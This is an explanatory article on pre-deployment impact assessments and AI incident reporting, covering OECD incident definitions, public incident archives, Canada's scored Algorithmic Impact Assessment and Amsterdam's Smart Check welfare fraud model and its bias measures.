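# Pre-deployment impact assessments and incident disclosure for AI systems

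## What impact assessments and incident reports are for

An organisation carries out an impact assessment before it uses an AI system, to set out whom the system may affect, what harm it may do and what the organisation will do about it. An incident report is a notice to an authority, other operators or the public that a system has caused harm or, under some rules, nearly caused it. Governments have used both for decades to manage other dangers, and since about 2018 researchers and legislators have been adapting them to AI.

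Impact assessments and incident reports are both needed, mostly because they come at different times. An assessment is a forecast made while people can still change the design, narrow the use or drop the project, but it covers only the failures that somebody thought of. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out that tests before release check for anticipated failures under controlled conditions, while real use brings attackers, unplanned applications and behaviour that nobody saw in testing. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that even perfectly designed safety policies will let some serious harm through, so somebody has to monitor systems after release.

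Incident reports are evidence about whether an impact assessment's predictions were right. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic model and predicts in its assessment that doctors will catch the model's errors. Reports of errors that doctors caught or missed show whether the prediction holds. The assessment also helps whoever investigates an incident determine whether the hospital overlooked the danger or foresaw it and chose a safeguard that failed. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence, because it can mean that the system is safe or that nobody reported its failures.

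### From environmental statements to algorithms

The impact assessment began with the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970. The act requires federal agencies to investigate the harm from any major project that would significantly affect the environment, and to publish their findings in an environmental impact statement, before they commit to the project, but it does not forbid harmful projects.

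Privacy law adopted impact assessments too. The E-Government Act of 2002 required US agencies to assess the privacy effects of new information systems that handle personal data. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required companies and public bodies to carry out data protection impact assessments when their use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. If the planned safeguards would still leave a high risk, the organisation must consult the national data protection authority.

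In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed the same for algorithms. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, addressed public agencies that use automated systems for such things as predictive policing, criminal risk scores and the evaluation of teachers. Their proposal had five elements:

- The agency assesses its existing and proposed systems itself, looking for unfairness, bias and other harm to the communities they affect.
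- It sets up a way for outside researchers to examine the systems over time.
- It tells the public which systems it has or wants, and publishes its assessments, before it acquires anything new.
- It invites public comment and answers it.
- The government gives people a way to challenge an inadequate assessment, or a harmful use that the agency has failed to correct.

Most of this list responds to gaps its authors saw in the European data protection assessment, which organisations need not publish and which has no built-in role for outside researchers or people who want to contest a decision. They also wanted the duty to apply however an agency acquired a system. The data analysis company Palantir had given its platform to the New Orleans police for free, so the platform never went through the purchasing process, where the city council might have noticed it.

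Reisman and colleagues wrote that environmental impact statements, the precedent for these assessments, have by no means solved environmental degradation, though observers credit them with making agencies more attentive to the environment and the public better informed. This claim about how officials behave is easier to support than a claim about cleaner air or water.

### Harm, hazard, risk and incident

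Reporting rules must define these words more precisely than everyday English does. The most widely used definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) drew on a comparison of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws, and based their definitions on the distinction between actual and potential harm.

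An AI *incident*, in their definition, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of *harm*:

- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

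The categories of harm are broad. Harm to health includes psychological harm, and harm to property includes a company's financial loss. Incidents include deliberate misuse and can occur before release, for instance when a developer infringes copyright by training a model on protected text. A *serious incident* involves death or comparably grave harm, and a *disaster* is a serious incident that may overwhelm a community's ability to cope.

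A *hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. *Risk* combines how probable a harmful event is with how severe its consequences would be. A chemical plant in a crowded district therefore carries a greater risk than an identical plant in a desert, even though an explosion is equally likely at both. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, which Perset and Aranda classify as a hazard.

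Incident reporting is *mandatory* when a law requires someone to report events above a stated threshold, and *voluntary* when people may report but need not. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, favour combining the two and adding a channel for ordinary citizens, who often see harm that a system's operator does not. In *confidential* reporting, the receiver knows who sent the report but conceals their identity from regulators, employers and the public. In anonymous reporting, the receiver does not know who sent it and so cannot ask them follow-up questions. Confidentiality matters most when the person with the best information is also the person who made the mistake. Who receives the report matters for the same reason, so *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats systems run by regulators separately from those run by agencies with no regulatory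 powers.

### A caught misdiagnosis under two definitions

The AI Incident Database is a public archive run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. Its editors define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. They put harms that have not yet occurred or been detected in a separate category, "issues".

If an AI system diagnoses a disease the patient does not have, but a doctor notices the error before treatment begins and nobody is hurt, the event is a hazard under the OECD's definition and an incident under the database's.

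| Event | OECD | AI Incident Database |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A false diagnosis leads to a harmful treatment | Incident | Incident |
| A doctor catches the false diagnosis before treatment | Hazard | Incident |
| Engineers find that the model misreads some scans, before it has affected any patient | Hazard | Issue |

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a similar case in an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system raised an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Protocol then called for intravenous fluids. The nurse, Adam Hart, saw that she had a dialysis catheter and refused, because her kidneys were failing and the fluid could have ended up in her lungs. A physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.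 The article doesn't say whether she had sepsis, so the error may have been in the treatment the alert triggered rather than in the diagnosis. The account is also one nurse's, and the hospital would not comment on the case. The AI Incident Database still lists it as *Incident 1374* (2026), though under the OECD's definition it is a hazard.

The line is less sharp than the table suggests. If a false diagnosis badly frightens a patient before the doctor corrects it, it causes psychological harm and so meets the OECD's definition. But whether a law requires realised harm still matters in practice. A legislator who makes only realised harm reportable will never hear from the hospital about the errors its staff caught, and those errors are the least harmful warning available. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" requires harm, while the "critical safety incident" of several US states includes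 one kind of event that doesn't have to hurt anyone.

### How AI incidents came to be recorded

Before any law required reports of AI incidents as such, two archives collected them, and both still depend on what somebody has already published.

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone may submit a report, usually a news article, and an editor decides whether to accept it and which incident it belongs to. One incident can have several reports. For example, the database groups several news reports about a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent and sent 24 Amazon workers in New Jersey to hospital. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) uses 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from the database, an average of between four and five reports per incident. The editors record allegations and do not rule on every factual claim.

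The OECD's monitor, which began in 2023, doesn't rely on submissions. The OECD's *AI Incidents* explains that it started with news reports because many incidents become public only through the press. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event gets the majority label. Another model writes the summary, fills in the type of harm and the country, and checks whether the event is already in the monitor.

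Automation lets the monitor cover far more events than human editors could, but it also produces many errors. On 5 December 2026 the OECD's *AIM* page listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards. One of the newest was a romance scam in Taiwan that used AI-generated photographs. The model labelled it an incident, although it was a hazard under the OECD's definition because bank staff and police stopped it before the 81-year-old target lost any money. The hazards of the same day included a speech by the head of MI6 and an investor's warning about human extinction. The page also listed the previous day's fall in the price of Bitcoin as two separate hazards. The press had attributed the fall to fears that AI would break Bitcoin's cryptography.

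### Why the counts are not rates

Journalists and politicians like to cite such totals as a measure of how dangerous AI is becoming. TIME, for example, wrote that reports of malicious use of AI had grown eightfold since 2022. That may reflect more harm per use, but the number cannot show it. What an archive holds is a product of three quantities:

*recorded incidents = number of uses × harmful incidents per use × share of those incidents that the archive records*

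Only the rate of harm per use measures how safe the systems are. Suppose people use a system 10 billion times in a year, one use in a million does harm, and an archive picks up 1% of the cases. The archive will hold 100 incidents. If use doubles the next year, the rate of harm halves, and the archive picks up 2% of the cases, it will add 200 incidents. That is twice as many as the year before, even though each use is half as likely to do harm.

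Aviation can measure deaths as a rate because airlines know how far they fly. The AI Incident Database's editors cite an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Nobody has an equivalent measure of use for AI. Developers know how many requests their own services handle, but there is no public total across companies, let alone one for each kind of use. Developers also can't count requests to models that people download and run on their own machines.

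The share of incidents that get recorded is just as unclear, and it changes over time. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database gained 109 entries between February and April 2026. Many described older events, such as a fake video of the footballer Luka Modrić from 2023, because Atherton, who edits the database, had been searching Balkan news sites for cases it had missed. A chart of new entries by month would show a rise in Balkan cases caused by that search. The OECD changed the method for its incident monitor in November 2024, when it replaced older classifiers with language models, and comparisons across that date are unreliable until staff have relabelled the earlier records. The monitor is also likely to count articles published more than four days after an event as a new event.

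Near misses are the least likely to be reported, since an error that hurt nobody seldom makes the news. In one set of 100 classified entries in the AI Incident Database, 41 involved harm, 15 involved a near miss, and the evidence was inconclusive for the other 44. People probably catch many more of AI's mistakes in time but don't report them outside their organizations. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, though other high-risk industries routinely collect them.

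The OECD acknowledges these limits, calling its records a subset of all incidents. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) analyses them as press coverage, tracking which themes gain or lose a share of attention. According to the monitor's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Because this figure depends on the total amount of AI news, it doesn't show whether incidents have become less frequent.

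The archives can prove that a kind of failure happens. A hospital assessing a sepsis alert needs only one well-described case, such as the Henderson case, to ask whether its own protocol makes an exception for dialysis patients.

### The common reporting framework

Archives and authorities cannot pool their incident reports if they record different facts. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out a standard form for the OECD, meant for both voluntary and mandatory schemes. They gathered 88 possible questions from four sources: the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, AI classification scheme and product recall portal. They automatically included the ten questions that appeared in at least three of the four sources, then added 19 to fill gaps, for a total of 29.

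Seven of the 29 are compulsory. A reporter must give a title, a description, supporting material and some details about themselves, and must state the type of harm, its severity and how the AI system was involved. The options for involvement include direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance or misuse, human error and breach of the law. Severity ranges from hazard to disaster, so a reporter can use the form for the misdiagnosis that was caught without anyone first deciding whether it was an "incident".

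A complete report need not give the date, the country, the name of the AI system or the organisation that built it, because those questions are optional. This makes sense for a member of the public who may not know the answers, but much less sense for a developer reporting on its own product. The framework does allow each authority to make more of the questions compulsory. The question closest to providing a denominator for incident rates is also optional. It asks how broadly the system is deployed, with answers such as "pilot project" and "widespread deployment", but does not ask for the number of users or uses.

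Perset and colleagues standardised what a report contains but left national law to decide who must file one, by when, and what the authority does next. The OECD also plans to let the public use this form to submit reports to its monitor, though its account of the monitor's methods describes that channel as still in development.

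## Canada's scored questionnaire for government algorithms

Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire to assess the impact of software that makes decisions about people or helps officials make them. A department that wants to use such software answers about a hundred questions. Most answers carry points, and the total determines which safeguards the department must adopt. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which departments have had to follow since April 2020, requires this assessment. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issued the directive, and its Secretariat maintains the questionnaire.

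### Which systems need an assessment

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets five conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

- One of about 97 federal institutions uses it.
- The institution developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
- It contributes to an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests.
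- It replaces or assists human judgement.
- It is in production, which includes any pilot whose results affect real people.

The directive can apply to software without AI and to systems that leave the final decision to an official. Software that summarises an applicant's file for an officer needs an assessment, as does a tool that screens CVs for government jobs. A spam filter doesn't, and neither does a program that applies an age limit written into a regulation. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) built two tools that approve the eligibility of routine work permit applicants using only rules that its staff wrote. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) states that the tools contain no AI or machine learning, but the department still had to assess them.

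The directive has large exemptions. It doesn't cover the Canada Revenue Agency because of the act that created the agency. The armed forces and national security systems are also exempt, though the government encourages departments to apply as much of the directive as they can to national security systems. Old systems are exempt unless a department changes them significantly. For example, a department can keep using a fraud model from 2018 without an assessment, and can retrain it if that doesn't significantly affect how the model works.

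A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when the result can still influence what it builds. It answers the questions again before launch, to check that its answers describe the system it built, and publishes that second version on the government's open data portal. After that, it must review the assessment on a schedule it chooses and whenever the system's function or scope changes.

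### How the score works

As of May 2026, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

| Group | Questions | Maximum points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
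| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Data quality, procedural fairness and privacy measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The two scores combine as follows:

*if the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum: current score = raw impact score*

*if the mitigation score is 80% of its maximum or more: current score = 0.85 × raw impact score*

The current score, as a percentage of the 169-point maximum, determines the impact level. A department gets the full 15% deduction if it has at least 62 mitigation points, and otherwise none. For example, a system with a raw score of 140, or 83% of the maximum, is at Level IV. With 62 mitigation points, its score drops to 119, or 70%, which puts it at Level III.

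Each level comes with fixed duties. The main ones, in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, are these:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | As Level III |
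| Explanation | General, published | Individual, for anyone refused a benefit or service | As Level II | As Level II |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human | A human |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head (the department's top official) | Treasury Board |

From Level II upwards, the department must also analyse how the system's effects differ by gender and other characteristics, and publish the peer review or a summary of it before launch. Only a new assessment can lower the system's level, even after the department has put these safeguards in place.

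### A benefits model, from answers to level

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model for employment insurance. The department has to recalculate a benefit when new information arrives about a claim. It has had about 300,000 of these recalculations a year since 2013, and the number rose above 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It can then close the claims where the model predicts no change, with random spot checks, and send the rest to officers.

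The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire. The older page for the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives maximum scores of 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation. The department's answers earned these risk points:

| Group | Points | Where they came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 2 | Service would be slower without the model |
| Decision | 1 | The decision concerns social assistance |
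| Impact | 9 | Partial automation (2); reversible effects (1); brief effects (1); "little to no impact" in five areas (1 each) |
| Data | 18 | Personal information (4), used in decisions about the same people (2); several data sources (4); links to other IT systems (4); security classification, control and collection of the data (4) |
| **Total** | **30** | |

The system and algorithm groups added no points. The mitigation score was 29 out of 46, or 63%, which was below the 37 points needed for the deduction, so the current score stayed at 30. That is 23.8% of 126, which is Level I. At that level the department did not have to get a peer review, notify claimants or do an analysis by gender.

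The insurance model would have reached Level II with three more points, which would have raised its score to 26.2%. A different answer to a single question could have added them. The department answered that the model makes no assessment requiring judgement or discretion, which added no points. IRCC answered yes to the same question about its rule-based permit tools, which added four. The same answer would have given the insurance model 34 points, or 27%. Answering yes to the question about intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation would also have added the three points needed.

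Another published assessment, apparently of the same model, reports a lower raw score, 27, but a higher impact level, II (Government of Canada, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*). Since 27 is only 21% of 126 points, the department probably used a version of the questionnaire with a lower maximum. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* describes how the Secretariat has changed the questions and scoring over the years. If both assessments cover the same model, it needed a peer review under one version but not the other, for reasons that probably have little to do with claimants.

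### Whether outsiders can check the score

The insurance assessment supports both critics and defenders of this method. Critics object that departments score themselves, and that a number makes their judgements look like measurements. Defenders can reply that a department has to publish its answers and can't choose the consequences of its score.

Anyone can use the published form to redo the arithmetic above, dispute an answer or find contradictions. For example, the department received four risk points for connecting the system to other IT systems, and one mitigation point for keeping the information in a closed system with no connections to any other. These answers seem to contradict each other. An assessment that only concluded in prose that the risk was low would be much harder to check this way.

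The department's reasons for its answers are weaker. It explained its answer of "little to no impact" on people's rights with a paragraph about reducing the backlog and officers' workload, and it reused that paragraph for the question on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy and for four others. It gave a better explanation for its answer on economic interests, writing that the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90% and that in the worst case it misclassifies someone who is owed a higher benefit. But the department didn't estimate how many people that would happen to or how much money they would lose, and it gave itself the lowest score for that question too.

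A published assessment can also leave out how the system works. IRCC keeps the rules in its permit tools secret to protect the immigration system from abuse. It still scored zero on the question about secrecy because the question covers only trade secrets.

Peer review is a stronger check than publication because the reviewer can see more than the form. When IRCC built a model for another kind of work permit, data scientists at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, reviewed it. Their task included validating the department's impact assessment, according to IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*. Reviewers can be government employees or paid contractors, so they are not fully independent, but they didn't build the system. The scheme's most serious flaw is probably that peer review starts at Level II, so a department that scores its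 system too low can avoid the reviewer who might have caught the mistake.

Some of the instructions make low scores easier to reach. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, but on the risk questions it means that a department that never looked for a problem can score the same as one that looked and found nothing. The older online version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, also let departments redo the questionnaire as often as they liked and stored the answers only on their own computers. A department could have tried different answers until the level fell without anyone outside knowing, though there is no evidence that any did.

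Even honest answers can produce a score that understates potential harm, because the 20 impact questions are worth at most 52 of the 169 points, or 31%. A system with the worst possible answer to all 20, and no points from the other groups, would be at Level II, which the Secretariat defines as "moderate impact". Real systems always score some points elsewhere, but this one would need 35 more before the directive required a human to make the final decision. The data group carries slightly more weight than the impact group, and it supplied 18 of the 30 points in the insurance example. The weights reflect a judgement about how much the handling of data matters compared with harm to people, which a department filling in the form can't correct.

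The questions have improved. An applicant whom a tool passes over may wait longer than one it approves, but IRCC reasoned in 2023 that its permit tools could do no harm because they could only approve people. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) added questions on whether being left out of a tool could hurt someone and how serious it would be to wrongly include or overlook people. Departments must also say whether they have checked for variables that stand in for protected characteristics, and whether clients, journalists or auditors have complained about the existing service.

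### What is known about compliance

Departments have published assessments for recent systems. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* shows that IRCC released one for study permit extensions in November 2025. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (February 2026) covers an AI tool that summarises veterans' claims. Counting these assessments would not give a compliance rate, because a department that wrongly decides its software plays no part in an administrative decision publishes nothing. Its system then looks the same as one the directive doesn't cover.

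A 2022 Government of Canada review identified "critical gaps and 'blind spots'" that limited the directive's effectiveness as departments automated more services. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) then extended the directive to internal matters such as hiring and security screening, and required departments to publish the assessment and the peer review findings before launch. The penalties remained vague, since under the 2023 text a department that ignores the directive faces whatever lawful measure the Treasury Board considers appropriate.

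That text also gave departments little reason to compare their predictions with what happened later. They had to monitor outcomes and publish information on how effective and efficient the system was, but the directive didn't specifically tell them to record complaints. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments document complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and use those records to correct problems. In the insurance case, such records could show how often the model closed a claim that should have led to a higher benefit. The records would stay inside the department, so the proposal falls short of incident disclosure. Before launching a system, departments would also have to send the Secretariat a summary of how they meet the directive.

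### The American assessments, which have no score

US federal agencies must complete impact assessments for "high-impact" AI under Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Neither these assessments nor the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment produces a score. AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The agency must describe the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its likely effects on privacy and civil rights, and its costs. Someone in the agency who did not develop the system reviews it, and an official signs to accept the remaining risk.

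Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following this and the memo's other minimum practices. They must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

The US requirement is narrower than Canada's. Software that summarises a file for an officer needs an assessment in Canada, while a US agency could conclude that the summary is one input among several and skip the assessment. The memo also doesn't require agencies to publish their assessments. The public gets an inventory of AI uses and summaries of the waivers, so people can see that an agency considers a system high-impact but, unlike readers of the Canadian insurance form, can't check the agency's reasoning.

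## What an assessment should contain, shown on Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

The value of an impact assessment without a score depends on the questions it answers. Four documents, each with a different emphasis, contain most of the questions worth asking.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act is the only one of the four that is law. It concerns high-risk systems, which the Act defines partly through a list of sensitive uses such as welfare, hiring and credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, a deployer must describe six things before it first uses such a system:

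- the processes in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it intends to use it;
- the kinds of people and groups that the use is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those people;
- how humans will oversee the system;
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including its internal governance and complaint procedures.

ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is a voluntary international standard on how to carry out and document these assessments. Its guidance also covers the data, the model, foreseeable misuse, thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, and approval of the result. The 2018 framework by Reisman and colleagues gives outsiders a larger role through public comment and access for researchers.

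*Assembling Accountability*, a study from the research institute Data & Society, compares impact assessments in fields such as privacy, human rights and the environment. It identifies ten shared components: a source of legitimacy, the actors and the forum they answer to, an event that triggers the assessment, a time frame, public access, public consultation, a method, assessors, impacts, and harms with redress. Most of these concern who has power over the assessment. The study also distinguishes the impacts that assessors measure from the harms that people suffer. For a hiring algorithm, the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is unfair exclusion from a job.

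Together the four documents list eleven items. The comparison with alternatives comes from an older source, the US environmental impact statement, which must include one.

| Item | What the assessment should settle | Main sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose and alternatives | What the system is for, and what else could achieve it | Article 27; environmental law |
| People affected | Who will feel the effects, including people who never use the system | Article 27; ISO/IEC 42005 |
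| Data and model | Where the data came from and how the model turns it into a result | ISO/IEC 42005 |
| Harms | How likely, severe and reversible each one is | Article 27; ISO/IEC 42005 |
| Differences between groups | Who bears more of the errors, and by which measure | Reisman and colleagues |
| Human oversight | Who can overrule the system, and at what point | Article 27 |
| Complaint and redress | How people can contest a result and what they get if they are right | Article 27; Data & Society |
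| Consultation | Whom the organisation asked and how it answered them | Reisman and colleagues; Data & Society |
| Conditions for refusal | Which findings would stop the launch | ISO/IEC 42005 |
| Monitoring | What the organisation will measure once the system is in use | ISO/IEC 42005; Reisman and colleagues |
| Signature | Who accepts the remaining risk | ISO/IEC 42005 |

Amsterdam did much of this for Smart Check, a model it built to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city's entry in the Dutch government's online Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection assessment, an AI impact assessment, a human rights assessment and a security review. The model still failed, and outsiders were able to study why.

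Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, requested the model in 2023 and published its findings in 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city disclosed its code and several versions of the model. Privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and sent back the totals, which the journalists had to take partly on trust. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures, though the results were substantively the same.

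### Purpose, alternatives and harms

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends the doubtful ones to investigators. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over this first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review story republished by the Pulitzer Center, cites a city projection that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt more than catching fraudsters, because recipients must repay any benefit they were not entitled to.

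The city compared the model with its caseworkers, which few governments do before they launch such a system. It is less clear whether the city seriously considered ways to help applicants without scoring them. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, discussed with a colleague whether the money for the model could have paid for staff to contact residents in person. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

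The model affected everyone who applied for welfare, including people whose applications were correct. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and payments may be late in the meantime. This harm was common, since more than half of the investigations into applications found no wrongdoing. It is also only partly reversible, because the city can pay a late benefit but can't undo a home visit. Missing a mistake in an application also does harm, because the applicant may have to pay back months of benefits later.

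### The data and the model

The city trained Smart Check on the outcomes of 3,400 earlier investigations. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each characteristic raised or lowered a score. The model used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided data that can stand in for ethnicity, such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

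The training data had two problems that an assessor could have spotted on paper. The labels came from the judgement of city staff, so the model could learn their prejudices, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to interpretation. The data also contained only people whom the city had already chosen to investigate. More than half of them were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they normally dealt with.

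### Four measures of unequal treatment

An assessment that promises "no bias" has to say which measure of bias it means. Lighthouse Reports gives four for the first version of Smart Check:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share: wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
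| False positive rate: wrong flags as a share of applicants who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate: wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

By the first three measures, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants. By the fourth it was biased against Dutch ones, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose the false positive share, reasoning that every group should carry an equal burden of needless investigations. That is a defensible choice, but it has a cost, which follows from how the measures relate:

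*false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate*

If the model flags one group more often than another, it can equalise their false positive shares only if a smaller proportion of its flags in the first group are wrong. Suppose it still flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants. Their false positive share would match the Dutch figure of 13.70% only if 25.8% of those flags were wrong, compared with 39.6% of the flags for Dutch applicants. The gap in the false discovery rate would more than double, from about 6 percentage points to about 14.

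The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

City staff corrected the model by changing how much weight each training case carried. Among people who had needed investigating, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those without. They did the reverse among people who had not needed investigating. Nationality was not an input to the model, but the model could use characteristics more common among non-Western applicants, and the new weights weakened the link between those characteristics and needing investigation. In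 the next tests, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests.

The correction dealt only with nationality. The gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, as one might expect from the formula. The gap in the false positive rate between full-time parents and other applicants also grew substantially, but the city missed this because its bias analysis didn't consider whether applicants had children. De Zwart had warned in a letter to the city that reweighting might help migrants on average and still leave migrant women worse off. A city can test more groups and combinations of groups, but each will contain fewer people, and the city still has to decide which gaps matter.

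### Human checks and complaints

Smart Check could not refuse anyone a benefit. According to the Algorithm Register, one employee checks whether a flagged application needs investigating, another investigates it, and a third decides on the benefit. The city also wrote instructions and trained staff so they wouldn't trust the model's label too readily.

These steps protect people fairly well against losing a benefit because of a wrong flag. They protect less well against a needless investigation, the harm the city most wanted to reduce, because only the first employee can stop a flag from leading to an investigation. Article 27 requires a description of human oversight, and a deployer could meet this requirement by describing all three steps without saying which harm each one prevents.

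The plans for handling complaints were less detailed. The register entry gives an email address but no procedure for contesting a flag. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls". An explainable model could help someone bring a complaint, but only if the city told them that the model had flagged them and why.

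### Whom the city consulted

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. The city first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. The council's comments improved the model by leading the city to use fewer variables and exclude age.

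After two more meetings, the council still opposed Smart Check. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check, because the members were so afraid of another scandal. They had reason to be afraid, because in an earlier Dutch scandal an algorithm's risk profiles of parents had led to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 of them.

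Elected politicians had even less say. City council members learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city planned to start it, and did not get a vote.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the pilot the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. More importantly, the accounts disagree about human review. The Pulitzer Center story describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' results on earlier applications.

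Smart Check sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. Its bias had also reversed, so that it now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than applicants of other nationalities.

Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cutoff of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants, few of whom need investigating. A rough calculation shows how a model that looks tolerable on its training data can overwhelm investigators with needless cases. Suppose that 70 of every 1,000 applicants need investigating, in line with the 7% that caseworkers flagged, and that the model performs as its first version did on Dutch applicants. It would wrongly flag 25.86% of the other 930, or about 240 people. The figures in the table imply that it would also catch about 44% of the 70, or 31 people. Investigators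 would then receive about 270 cases, up from 70, and nearly nine in ten would be needless. These are illustrative figures, not the pilot's results.

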